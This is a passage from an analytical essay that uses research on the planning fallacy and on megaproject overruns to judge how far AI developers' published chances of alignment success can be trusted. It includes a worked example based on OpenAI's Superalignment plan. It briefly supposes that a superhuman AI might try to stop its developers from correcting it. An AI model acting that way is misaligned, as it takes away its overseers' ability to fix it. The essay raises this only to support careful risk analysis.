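The bias appeared in all four 1994 studies that asked people about their own work and in all four comparable experiments from 2000. The two sets of results are only partly independent, because the teams shared three members and their participants were mostly Canadian undergraduates. Yudkowsky also describes a cross-cultural study in which Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days early and finished one day early.

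Other researchers have found exceptions. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, report that people tend to *overestimate* the duration of tasks that take less than two minutes. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, published by the Project Management Institute, compares forecasts with outcomes in two sets of projects and finds little or no planning fallacy in one of them, for cost or duration.

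According to *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, people underestimate how long tasks will take partly because it is pleasant to expect an easy task. In earlier experiments the paper reviews, paying people for accurate predictions reduced the bias, and paying them to finish quickly made it worse. Estimating in a group can also make it worse. In a 2005 study by Buehler, Messervey and Griffin, reported in *The Psychologist*, people estimating together focused on strengths such as their team-mates' ability. The researchers suggested combining individual forecasts instead.

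### Arnold's planning exercise

Raymond Arnold, who writes about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, ran an informal exercise closer to the problem of getting a plan right the first time. He asked people to work out a complete solution to each level of a puzzle game before making a move. When they got stuck, they tended to assume, with too much confidence, that the game worked the way their plan needed. Arnold thought this should make people pessimistic about plans that sidestep today's machine learning and try to solve the hard problem on the first attempt, though he agreed that the lessons weren't obvious.

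A commenter replied that if the exercise shows that people reason badly about unfamiliar things, it is equally a reason to distrust arguments that AI will end in disaster. Others answered that the error was more specific, in that people believed an assumption *because* their plan would fail without it. One of them concluded that plans should meet a much higher standard of evidence. Another compared alignment to designing a new cipher, where many things must go right and an attacker needs only one flaw.

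The cipher comparison is right about ciphers, but applying it to alignment assumes that a plan has many separate points of failure and no second chances, and those assumptions are much of what people disagree about. The point about needed assumptions is stronger because it gives a reason to check the assumptions a plan can't do without, especially if nobody questioned them until the plan depended on them. But people committed to a pessimistic conclusion can protect its assumptions in the same way, so the original reply still has some force. Arnold acknowledged some confirmation bias of his own and put his p(doom) "somewhere between 10% and 90%". The exercise is anecdotal, and puzzle designers deliberately make the obvious solution fail, which nature doesn't do, though a misaligned AI might.

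### From late essays to alignment plans

Getting from these experiments to the success probability of an alignment plan takes several further premises, and some are weak.

The experiments measured lateness, which bears most directly on readiness (whether the method is finished in time). Suppose a team expects its research to take 12 months and expects dangerous AI in 18. If the research overran by the same proportion as the theses, it would take almost 20 months, and the plan would fail. But building the AI is also a project, and if it runs late too, the researchers get more time. The experiments give much less reason to doubt efficacy (whether the method works at all), because more time wouldn't fix a method that can't work.

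Another premise is that the bias extends to work nobody has done before. The planning fallacy is defined as ignoring the record of similar work, and nobody has a record of aligning superhuman AI. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that some problems are "essentially unique", with little or no relevant history. *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2007) found that underestimation disappears when a task is novel, as their memory explanation predicts. But the honours thesis was the least familiar task in the 1994 studies and had the longest delays. An alignment plan also contains many familiar tasks, such as hiring people, writing software and running experiments, and a team could underestimate each of these despite having done similar work before.

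Generalizing from students to companies looks safer, because AI developers plan in groups and face strong rewards for speed, both of which made the bias worse in experiments. A company might also deliberately understate the difficulty to win support. It can hire independent reviewers, which no student in these studies had, but their judgement will depend partly on what the company shows them.

Many AI researchers publicly give high probabilities of catastrophe, but they can still commit the planning fallacy. Buehler and colleagues found that people were gloomy about projects in general but confident about their own. Someone can likewise put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and still be too hopeful about their own team's method. Evan Hubinger's remark that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for superintelligence is hard to read as an example of this, because it describes no plan that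 he could be too hopeful about.

The weakest premise would be that the size of the bias carries over from students to AI developers. Students who were 74 percent sure of their forecasts met them 37 percent of the time, but these figures depend on how early a date the students chose and how easily they could put the work off. Neither factor has a counterpart in the question of whether an alignment method works at all, so the figures don't justify halving a developer's published number. The experiments are some reason to suspect that the number is too high, but they don't show by how much. Large engineering projects that attempted something new are a better place to look for the size of the error.

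## Cost and schedule overruns in novel engineering

In the 1990s the Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg wanted to know how often large projects deliver what their planners promise. Nobody had collected the data, so he started by collecting it for 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. By 2023, when he and the journalist Dan Gardner published *How Big Things Get Done*, his database held more than 16,000 projects of over 20 types.

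Gardner told Mind Tools (2023) that just under half of the projects came in on budget, and about 8.5 percent came in both on budget and on time. Only 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits, according to extracts from the book in Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. The shares were almost the same in the figures for 22,000 projects that Flyvbjerg's colleague Alexander Budzier gave in July 2026 in the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure*.

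A project can miss its targets and still work, so the 99.5 percent figure is not a failure rate. A railway that opens a month late and carries slightly fewer passengers than forecast has missed two of its three targets, but it still works. Budzier gives the example of the Sydney Opera House, which took 14 years instead of five and cost 15 times its estimate, and is now one of the best-known buildings in the world. A project can also finish on time and fail. In another of Budzier's examples, a German supermarket company finished a new accounting system on schedule, at a cost of €500 million, and the system won awards. Fifteen months later a new chief executive scrapped it because it didn't fit the business.

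Most of the data concern lateness and cost, so they are more relevant to whether an alignment method will be ready in time than to whether it will work at all.

### Averages and tails

An overrun is the actual cost or duration divided by the planned one, less one, so a $100 million bridge that ends up costing $150 million has a 50 percent overrun. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compare cost overruns for 11,011 projects of 23 types. They remove inflation and measure from the final decision to build. These are some of their results:

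| Project type | Projects | Mean cost overrun | Share more than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Tunnels | 69 | 36% | 28% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

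IT projects and dams have nearly the same mean cost overrun, but dams are twice as likely to run more than 50 percent over budget. The IT mean is high because of a small number of very large overruns. Flyvbjerg and Gardner put the mean overrun among the worst 18 percent of IT projects at 447 percent, which implies that the other 82 percent cost about 10 percent less than planned on average. Someone starting an IT project should therefore expect to finish near the budget, but prepare for a roughly one-in-five chance of a far larger overrun.

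Statisticians call a distribution like this fat-tailed, because extreme results are much more common than under a bell curve. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe the projects that went over budget with a Pareto distribution, in which the share of projects whose cost exceeds *x* times the estimate is proportional to 1/*x*^α. They found an α of 2.63 for solar, wind, pipelines and electricity transmission, so doubling *x* leaves about a sixth as many projects above it. For everything else α is 0.97, and doubling *x* leaves about half as many. When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, and the average of a sample tends to rise as more extreme overruns are added. Real overruns can't be infinite, since owners run out of money or give up, but an average overrun for nuclear plants or IT systems is much less reliable than it looks.

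Flyvbjerg and colleagues credit the difference to modularity. Builders of a solar farm install the same panel thousands of times and learn as they go, while most nuclear plants are largely one-offs. Flyvbjerg and Gardner say of anyone building a nuclear plant: "You have no choice but to get it right the first time." The statistical test of the modularity explanation is weaker than its p-values suggest, because the four project types that Flyvbjerg and colleagues classify as modular are the four that performed best. A better test would ask engineers to rate each type for modularity without seeing the costs. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it is relevant to alignment plans because they may also have to work the first time.

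### Disputes over the data

Much of this information came privately from project owners, so outsiders can't easily check it. Budzier also runs an advisory firm that sells forecasts based on such records, so he benefits if people think ordinary forecasts are bad. But other researchers have found a similar pattern. Hurley describes a Boston University dataset of 662 energy projects built between 1936 and 2024. The average project cost 40 percent more than expected and the average nuclear plant 102.5 percent more, while solar and transmission projects often came in under budget.

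Some construction researchers object to how Flyvbjerg measures overruns. If a city adds two stations to a railway after approving it, the extra cost counts toward the overrun even though it isn't a forecasting error. Flyvbjerg answers that he measures from the estimate at the final decision because that estimate persuaded people to build. The right measure depends on the question. The extra stations should count if a government wants to know what it will end up paying, but not if someone is studying how well engineers forecast.

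Flyvbjerg and colleagues think their sample is, if anything, too favourable, because organisations that keep good records and share them tend to be better managed than average.

### New technology in process plants

None of this isolates the effect of novelty. Nuclear plants are also huge, complicated and heavily regulated, and any of these could explain their overruns. Oxford Global Projects' *Technical annex OGP nuclear power reference classes* compares first-of-a-kind nuclear plants with later ones and finds no significant difference in cost overruns. The first-of-a-kind plants did better on schedule. But the firm had cost data for only seven of them and schedule data for five, which it considers too few for reliable estimates.

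The best measurement of novelty comes from a much older study, *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981). The research institute RAND produced it for the US Department of Energy. It covered 44 plants in the United States and Canada that make chemicals, fuels and metals. Most used some new technology, and a few standard plants served as a baseline. The 34 participating companies supplied cost estimates from different stages of each project, and 106 estimates for 40 plants were usable. The researchers then removed the effects of inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and changes in what the owner wanted the plant to produce.

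Even after these adjustments, estimates made during research and development averaged 49 percent of the final cost, so a typical plant cost about twice its first estimate. Estimates made at the last stage averaged 93 percent. The outside factors that these adjustments removed, which companies often blame, accounted for only about a quarter of the underestimation.

Their equation for predicting the error is

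estimated cost ÷ actual cost = 1.122 − 0.0030*N* − 0.0213*I* − 0.0114*S* + 0.0011*C* − *kD*.

- *N* is the percentage of the estimated cost that goes on technology nobody has used commercially.
- *I* is how much trouble engineers had with impurities during development, from 0 to 5.
- *S* is the number of linked steps in the process.
- *C* is the percentage of three easily forgotten items, such as land, that the estimate includes. It probably reflects how detailed the estimate is.
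- *D* is how poorly defined the project is, from 2 (design complete and site studied) to 8 (neither begun).
- *k* is 0.064 if the process is still in research and development, and 0.040 once engineers have demonstrated it on a large scale.

For a six-step plant whose estimate includes one of the three items, the ratio is 0.85, an overrun of about 18 percent, if the process is standard, there are no impurity problems and the project is poorly defined (*D* = 6). If half of the cost is instead for new technology, the impurity score is 3 and the process is still in research, the ratio falls to about 0.5 and the plant costs about twice its estimate. If the company waits to make its estimate until it has demonstrated that same process and mostly finished the design (*D* = 3), the ratio rises to 0.76 and the overrun drops to 32 percent, so most of the error in the second case came from estimating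 too early.

A developer that published a success probability today would be making the second kind of estimate, one for technology still in research and a plan with few details. The equation can't be used to calculate how much to correct that probability, because it predicts the cost of chemical plants. It explains 83 percent of the variation in the estimates, but the researchers chose its variables after trying many others on the same plants, so it would probably do worse on new ones. They advise companies to fit a similar equation to their own projects before relying on it.

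### New technology and lost output

The RAND team also recorded how well 43 of the plants worked, which is rarer in this literature and closer to the question of whether a plan will work. They measured output from the seventh to the twelfth month after start-up, when a plant should have got over its early problems. Planners usually assume output of 85 to 95 percent of design capacity, but these plants averaged 72 percent, and 22 of the 43 fell short of 85 percent. Nearly a quarter of the plants produced 50 percent or less, including three that produced 25 percent or less.

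The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94 percent, and the others averaged 66 percent. In the researchers' equation, each new step lowers output by about 10 percentage points, whether the step is cheap or expensive. Handling solids instead of liquids or gases reduces it by another 18, and trouble with waste during development reduces it by up to 20. Adding proven steps makes no detectable difference. The researchers' explanation is that the steps form a chain in which one failure can stop the whole plant, and proven steps very rarely fail.

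Engineers can base their equations for how heat and material flow through a plant on measurements from earlier plants, or calculate them from theory. The researchers were most surprised to find that output is about 33 percentage points lower when the equations come entirely from theory than when they come entirely from measurements, on top of the losses from new steps.

For an alignment plan, this suggests counting the untried parts that everything else depends on, and asking how much of the plan rests on theory that nobody has checked against a working system. The comparison is imperfect because engineers could go into a plant that performed poorly and fix it, while a superhuman AI might try to stop its developers from doing the same. But developers can test much of an alignment method on today's models at little cost, which the builders of a chemical plant could not do at full scale.

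### Webb, ITER and NASA's other projects

The James Webb Space Telescope is a good example of why to distinguish lateness from failure. In 1999 NASA expected it to cost about $1 billion. By 2011 the estimate was $8.8 billion, and launch was expected more than a decade later than first planned, according to *James Webb Space Telescope* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal spending for Congress. NASA had set an official baseline of just under $5 billion in 2009, and *James Webb Space Telescope, SLS Megarocket Drive Up Cost and Schedule Growth* gives a later estimate of nearly $9.7 billion. That is about twice the 2009 baseline and about ten times the 1999 estimate.

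The telescope launched in December 2021, unfolded successfully where no repair crew could reach it, and has returned data ever since. Some of the delay probably helped. The GAO attributes several of the postponements to problems that engineers found while assembling and testing the spacecraft, when they could still fix them. If NASA had been racing a rival to launch first, it might have flown with those faults. AI developers in a close race could face the same choice between fixing faults and finishing first, so the record of projects that were free to run late may make their chances of success look better than they are.

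ITER, the international fusion experiment in France, is harder to classify because it is late but nobody can yet say whether it works. When its members signed the construction agreement in 2006, they hoped to start it up in 2016. In 2024, the project announced that research would begin in 2034 and full operation with fusion fuel in 2039.

Most of NASA's large projects do much better than Webb. The GAO's *NASA: Assessments of Major Projects* (2025) covers 53 projects that had finished development since 2009 or were close to finishing, and 30 of them stayed less than 15 percent over budget. Three projects in the Artemis moon programme accounted for almost half of the overruns, which is another fat tail. But NASA sets these baseline budgets only after it has developed the new technology and produced a preliminary design, so the official figures leave out the period when the RAND estimates were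 worst.

The GAO's *NASA: Assessments of Major Projects* (2026) attributes almost 75 percent of the current portfolio's accumulated overruns to the Orion crew capsule. In April 2026 Orion carried astronauts around the moon and brought them home safely.

### Why the estimates are too low

Overruns may come from honest optimism, as in the student experiments, or from lying. Flyvbjerg and Holm argue that people who value honest numbers "should not trust" the cost estimates of a project's promoters. Flyvbjerg calls deliberate understatement "strategic misrepresentation". A promoter who gives the true cost may lose funding to one who understates it, and by the time the true cost is known, the project is half built and too expensive to abandon.

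One argument for deceit is that the errors nearly always go the same way and haven't shrunk in 70 years, as they should have if forecasters were making honest mistakes and learning from them. But the planning fallacy also produces errors in one direction, and people commit it even when they know their own record, so the pattern fits both explanations. The RAND plants are evidence that deceit isn't the whole explanation. Private companies were spending their own money on them, so the researchers expected much less room for deliberate understatement than in government work, but the first estimates were still only half of the final cost. However, managers can also mislead their own company's board.

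Overruns can also appear when every estimator is honest and unbiased. Suppose a government has ten railway schemes to choose from, each of which would cost $100 million. The estimates are right on average, but they vary with a standard deviation of $20 million. If the government picks the scheme with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about $69 million, and the railway will go about 45 percent over budget, because choosing the lowest estimate tends to select the largest underestimate. Flyvbjerg measures overruns from the final decision, which avoids part of this problem because contractors often bid later, but it doesn't help if the owner has already chosen the scheme that looked cheapest.

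Honest optimism, deliberate distortion and selection could all affect estimates for an alignment plan. A developer can correct for honest optimism by studying its record. A developer that distorts its estimates to reassure investors or regulators would probably distort the correction too, so someone else has to make it. Selection can lead to overestimates even without bad behaviour. A company that compares ten alignment methods and adopts the one with the highest estimated chance of working has probably adopted one of the more overestimated ones.

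In Budzier's research, the strongest predictor of a cost blowout is people on the project saying that it is unique. Flyvbjerg's *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) argues that such managers think they have nothing to learn from other projects. That may be right, but the pattern could also arise because projects that really are unusual are harder, and their managers correctly describe them as unique.

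### Hirschman's hiding hand

In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman suggested that underestimating difficulty can be useful, an idea he called the "hiding hand". He thought that people underestimate both the obstacles ahead and their own ability to overcome them. They therefore start projects they would have refused had they known how hard the work would be, and then improvise their way to success.

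Flyvbjerg rejects Hirschman's idea. If it were generally true, projects with large cost overruns should also bring larger benefits than expected. The Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021) summarises a study by Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester, which found that costs were underestimated and benefits overestimated on average, and that types of project with large cost overruns also tended to have large benefit shortfalls. Flyvbjerg and Gardner attribute Hirschman's mistake to survivorship bias, because people tell stories about troubled projects that succeeded and forget the rest.

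In about 20 percent of cases in the same study, however, unexpected benefits more than made up for the overrun, according to ENR's *Study: Cost-Benefit Analyses for Projects Are 'Worse than Worthless'*. The researchers cautioned that they had few benefit figures for most types of project. Hirschman's defenders say that Flyvbjerg is testing a claim Hirschman never made. They read him as describing something that sometimes happens, based on a handful of World Bank projects, and as caring more about how people solve problems than about average returns. This defence seems fair, but it also makes the hiding hand much less useful to planners, who need to know how often it happens.

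The hiding hand works only if builders survive the problems they hit and have time to think of solutions. Anyone who hopes that AI developers will improvise in the same way assumes that the first serious failure will leave them able to try again.

### Projects that never worked

An overrun can be measured only once a project has a final cost, so abandoned projects drop out of the data. Flyvbjerg measures costs up to the day a project goes live, and the RAND plants had all reached operation. In an earlier phase of the RAND research, the team looked at ten energy plants. Companies had built only four of them, and three of those performed poorly. The other six could not have appeared in a study of finished plants, although a company may cancel a plant for reasons unrelated to whether it would work.

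A table of cost overruns can list a project that was completed but failed as merely expensive. Japan completed its Monju fast-breeder reactor in 1995, had a fire there the same year, and closed it permanently in 2016 after spending about $12 billion. The reactor had supplied practically no electricity.

The best argument against this pessimism is that some extremely hard projects have met their aims. The Manhattan Project produced an atomic bomb in about three years, and its first test, in July 1945, succeeded. Apollo landed people on the moon in 1969, meeting the deadline President Kennedy had set eight years earlier. A forecast based on typical success rates would have been too pessimistic about either project.

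The Manhattan Project and Apollo both had enough money and time to continue after serious failures, which may not be true of an alignment plan. The Manhattan Project built several kinds of plant to make bomb material because nobody knew which would work, and when its first design for a plutonium bomb proved unworkable in 1944, it switched to another. Apollo lost three astronauts in a fire on the ground in 1967, redesigned the capsule, and sent two crews around the moon before attempting a landing.

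Successful crash programmes are also better remembered than failed ones. The Soviet Union's N1 moon rocket failed on all four of its launches before the government cancelled it. Germany's wartime nuclear programme never produced a working reactor. The United States spent about 15 years and $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber, but never flew it on nuclear power. A fair estimate of the success rate of crash programmes would have to count these failures and others that few people have heard of, and nobody has a complete list.

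Better base rates exist in fields where many teams attempt the same kind of thing and someone counts the failures. About one in ten drug candidates that enter human trials reaches the market, with published estimates ranging from about 8 to 14 percent. Most of those that fail had looked promising in animals. Alignment researchers similarly test their methods on today's models and hope the results will carry over to more capable ones. The comparison is limited, because drug companies start many trials expecting most to fail, while an AI developer presumably wouldn't rely on a method it gave a one-in-ten chance of working.

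By most counts, between a third and a half of new rocket designs fail on their first attempt to reach orbit, and newcomers do worse than established builders. SpaceX, Rocket Lab, Virgin Orbit and Firefly all failed on their first attempt but later reached orbit, SpaceX on its fourth try. Their eventual success is a better guide to alignment than their first launches only if dangerous faults in AI show up early, in systems that developers can still correct.

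## Correcting an estimate by the record of similar projects

A forecaster who knows how similar projects turned out still has to decide how to weigh that record against the details of the new plan. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to combine the two in the report that introduced the planning fallacy. Their example is a publisher predicting the sales of a new book.

1. Choose a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to learn from. The publisher could use all hardcover novels, books on the same topic or books by the same author.
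2. Find out how the cases in that class turned out. Suppose such books sell 4,000 copies on average.
3. Make an estimate from the details of the case. The publisher loves the manuscript and guesses 12,000.
4. Judge how well such guesses have predicted results, as a correlation *r* between 0 (useless) and 1 (perfect).
5. Move the guess toward the class average:

corrected estimate = class mean + *r* × (own estimate − class mean).

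With an *r* of 0.6, the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

A publisher with no records can get a rough value for *r* by estimating how often they could tell which of two manuscripts would sell more. If they would be right in a proportion *p* of pairs, *r* is about 2*p* − 1, so 80 percent gives 0.6. People tend to overestimate *p* because hindsight makes past results look more predictable than they were.

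The correction is needed because people match their forecasts to their impressions. An editor who thinks a manuscript is better than 95 percent of its rivals will predict sales in the top 5 percent, although sales also depend on much that the editor can't see. One objection is that a forecaster who makes this correction will almost never predict an exceptional success. Kahneman and Tversky accept this but answer that a forecaster can identify a few exceptional cases only by mislabelling many ordinary ones as exceptional.

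Knowing the details of a case also narrows the range of likely results less than most people expect. Under standard assumptions, the range for a single case is the range for its class multiplied by √(1 − *r*²). When *r* is 0.4, the range for the case is 92 percent as wide as the range for the class.

One limitation of applying the formula to an alignment plan is that it corrects for extreme estimates, not for optimism. Suppose the projects in a class took 18 months on average and their planners had predicted an average of 12. A new team that also predicts 12 months is typical, so its forecast should become 18. With an *r* of 0.6, the formula gives only 14.4, because it assumes that planners are right on average.

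The other limitation is that multiplying by the correlation can overcorrect probabilities. A perfectly calibrated forecaster needs no correction, but the correlation between their forecasts and the results will still be well below 1, because a plan with a 60 percent chance either works or doesn't. A better multiplier is the share of the difference between two estimates that shows up in the results. If plans rated at 90 percent succeed 20 percentage points more often than plans rated at 50 percent, the multiplier is 20/40, or 0.5.

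### Reference class forecasting

Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a method for public works called reference class forecasting. The forecaster raises the planners' figure by a percentage, called an uplift, based on past overruns. This removes the optimism that planners share, because the uplift is based on the difference between what past planners predicted and what happened. Kahneman and Tversky had suggested something similar for new products, since projects that look too different to compare by cost may still be comparable by percentage overrun.

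The size of the uplift depends on how much risk the owner will accept. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports that, based on Flyvbjerg's data, rail projects need an uplift of 40 percent for an even chance of staying within budget and 68 percent for a 90 percent chance. Planners who priced a railway at $1 billion would therefore ask for $1.4 billion or $1.68 billion.

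In 2003, the UK made the method compulsory for Treasury projects above £40 million and transport projects above £5 million (Park, 2021, *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*). Under the Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, appraisers should adjust costs, benefits and durations using data from past or similar projects, then allow for what is unusual about the current project. Denmark later introduced its own requirement, and several other governments have used the method on individual projects. The American Planning Association endorsed it in April 2005 (Flyvbjerg, *From Nobel Prize to project management*), but few American planners adopted it.

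Flyvbjerg and Kahneman disagreed about whether the method would work on planners who deliberately understate costs. Flyvbjerg expected it to help little where politics was the main cause of error. Kahneman told Park that it should still help, because it uses past results directly, as long as an independent body checks the estimates. Planners who know that someone will raise their figure can also start from a lower one. An AI developer who expects someone to lower its success probability could likewise start from a higher one.

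### Does it improve forecasts?

Flyvbjerg reports that the first projects to use the method included the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail railway. Both opened years late and over budget, but two projects are too few to judge the method by.

Park compared 39 large UK transport projects approved after 2003 with 50 public projects that the Treasury had reviewed before the change. Cost overruns averaged 38 percent in the earlier group and 5 percent in the later one. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the Treasury had reviewed a different mix of projects and Park could no longer get the individual records.

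A comparison with 68 American transport projects is more informative. Their planners did not use reference class forecasting, yet the average overrun was only 7.7 percent. But American planners aim for budgets with a 70 percent chance of being enough, while British planners aim for 50 percent. When Park raised the British budgets to the American standard, the British projects came in 4.7 percent under budget on average. That makes the difference between the countries about 12 percentage points, which seems a more believable size for the method's effect than 33.

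The British budgets were also better calibrated. They were supposed to be enough for 50 percent of projects and were enough for 62 percent, a difference that could easily be chance with only 39 projects. American budgets were supposed to be enough for 70 percent and were enough for 53 percent. One British project still went 176 percent over budget, and another came in 58 percent under. These results show better forecasts but not necessarily cheaper roads, because a larger budget makes an overrun less likely even if the project costs just as much.

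Most of the 61 studies in the review by Cantarelli and colleagues favour the method, with some exceptions. Iceland's road agency had no clear reason to adopt it, because its forecasts were already good. Traditional estimates of the cost of dismantling nine American nuclear plants sometimes did better than the method. A study of 57 dams financed by the World Bank found that the method would have stopped some bad projects but also some good ones, with no overall gain. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019) followed a large Danish project for years and concluded that the method had not made the project's estimates more accurate.

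One of the reviewed studies found that reference class forecasting outperformed the alternatives only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. Another found no statistically validated tests of the method outside engineering. So the evidence for it is fairly good for roads and buildings, but there is very little for research programmes, which alignment plans resemble more closely.

### An illustration: OpenAI's four-year plan

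OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) is one of the few alignment plans with a date that a forecaster could correct. It announced a plan for an automated alignment researcher, with the goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" in four years, using 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured. OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and said success was not guaranteed. Its standard for success was a solution with evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community.

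The following calculation is an illustration, because nobody has a record of similar projects to take the numbers from. Suppose OpenAI has five years before someone builds an AI that needs the solution. The work will be ready if the actual time divided by the planned time is no more than 5/4, or 1.25. Suppose also that this ratio is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a median of *m* and a spread of 0.6. About two thirds of projects then fall within a factor of 1.8 of the median, in either direction. The chance of finishing in time is

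Φ(ln(1.25 ÷ *m*) ÷ 0.6),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The table gives the result for five years and for two other deadlines.

| Years available | Median ratio 1.2 | Median ratio 1.5 | Median ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38% | 25% | 12% |
| 5 | 53% | 38% | 22% |
| 8 | 80% | 68% | 50% |

A median ratio of 1.5 is not especially pessimistic, since the students in the thesis experiment took 64 percent longer on average than their best estimates. It may even be too low, because OpenAI's four years was a goal, and companies often set goals that they don't expect to meet. The deadline affects the chance about as much as the overrun does. With a median ratio of 1.5, a deadline three years later raises the chance from 38 to 68 percent.

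These figures cover only readiness, the chance of finishing in time. If the method also has a 50 percent chance of working, the five-year figures fall to 26, 19 and 11 percent. If there is also a 60 percent chance that the company carries out the plan, they fall to about 16, 11 and 7 percent.

OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. The company said it would integrate the work into its other research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never got close to the promised computing power. Managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. One source said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years,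 or almost nothing until the fourth year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

A record of overruns contains only projects that someone finished, so a forecaster could not have used it to predict a failure to follow through. Estimating the chance of follow-through would take a different record, perhaps of how many companies delivered the resources they had promised for research with no product attached.

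### The reference class problem

The calculation leaves out where the median ratio comes from. A forecaster would have to take it from a set of past projects, and different sets give different ratios.

A plan to align or control superhuman AI belongs to many classes of project at once, such as first attempts at a new technology and research programmes at rich companies. If the success rates of these two classes differ, probability theory doesn't determine which one is the plan's chance of success. Using only cases that belong to both classes gives a more similar set of cases, but a smaller one. The narrowest class contains only the plan itself. Its success rate is 0 or 1, but nobody knows which until the plan has succeeded or failed.

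Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects the main accounts of probability, including degrees of belief, though people often treat it as a problem only for those who define probability as frequency. Someone who never counts past cases still has to decide which features of the plan are relevant, and that choice can change the estimate.

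Suppose a developer gives its plan a 70 percent chance, and experience suggests a multiplier of 0.3 for such estimates. If the class of similar projects is drug candidates entering human trials, about 10 percent of which reach the market, the corrected figure is 0.1 + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0.1), or 28 percent. If the class is first launches of new rockets, about 60 percent of which succeed, the figure is 63 percent. If the class is the chemical and fuel plants in the RAND study, about three quarters of which produced more than half of their design output, the figure is 74 percent. The less well developers' own estimates predict outcomes, the more the corrected figure depends on the choice of class.

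Engineers have found some partial remedies. One is to give more weight to the past cases that most resemble the new one. In an experiment that Cantarelli and colleagues describe, this gave better forecasts than a regression model. Another is to match cases by difficulty instead of industry. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so one group of researchers recommends comparing a proposed plant with projects of similar novelty and complexity in other fields. A forecaster could do the same for alignment, but people disagree about what makes alignment difficult, so they would also disagree about which cases match.

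Flyvbjerg has argued that past cases help most with projects an organisation has never attempted. A city building its first tram can learn a lot from other cities' trams, but an AI developer can't learn from other developers in the same way, because none has yet aligned a superhuman AI.

The problem is easier with many forecasts. A hospital that predicts outcomes for thousands of patients can check its predictions separately for smokers, people over 60 and many other overlapping groups, and adjust them until they match the results in each. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues for this use of statistics but concludes that statistics alone can't settle the probability for one individual. The same limit applies to a company with a single plan for superhuman AI, because it needs the probability for one case.

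### The dispute over the "outside view"

Writers on AI risk have argued about this since at least 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson treated advanced AI as the next in a short series of jumps in economic growth, after farming and industry. If it resembled those two, the world economy would go from doubling in about 15 years to doubling in a week to a month. Yudkowsky replied that estimating from past cases, or taking the "outside view", works when the new case is as similar to the old ones as this year's Christmas shopping is to last year's. He thought a self-improving AI would work too differently from farms and factories, so forecasters had to reason about causes. He later complained that people use the phrase "outside view" to end arguments, with each side choosing the past cases that support its position.

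Each side found a real weakness in the other's approach. Two past jumps are very little data, and choosing them already assumes a theory about what AI will do. But almost everyone with a failing project believes theirs is different, and someone reasoning from causes gets no warning when that belief is wrong.

Daniel Kokotajlo suggested in 2021 that people on LessWrong stop using the term "outside view". By then they were applying it to trends, analogies, expert opinion and even the feeling that an idea sounds strange. Kokotajlo argued that forecasting research supports a much narrower method, counting outcomes in a well-defined class, and that people were giving loose analogies undeserved credibility by using the same name for them. This seems right. Comparing alignment to the Apollo program, for example, supplies only one case, which isn't a distribution from which to estimate a probability.

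### Steam engine, Apollo or P versus NP

People who work on alignment often make this kind of comparison. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a graph of how hard alignment might be, on a scale from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to P versus NP. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, has been open for more than 50 years.

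Evan Hubinger used the graph in a November 2025 essay to discuss how hard alignment might be. He thinks that if developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, alignment is no harder than the steam engine, and he doesn't expect them to fail. But he thinks it could still be as hard as Apollo, because developers haven't yet faced the difficult part and people can still read what a model did and see what was wrong with it. He is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP.

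Critics on LessWrong replied that even the steam engine should not reassure anyone. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, but Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot did not build a steam-powered vehicle until 1769. It had no brakes, which no earlier steam machine had needed, and Cugnot reportedly drove it into a wall. If the first crash had killed everyone, even an easy engineering problem would have ended in disaster.

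Others answered that a fair reading of the graph already covers this, because putting alignment at the level of the steam engine means that developers will be able to find and fix their mistakes. One side uses "the steam engine" to describe how hard the ideas are, while the other also uses it to describe how many failures the builders can survive. Inventors who kept trying did build good steam engines, so the historical rate of eventual success is close to 100 percent, but the rate of getting a new kind of steam machine right the first time is much lower. A forecaster who chooses the steam engine as a comparison still has to say which rate applies.

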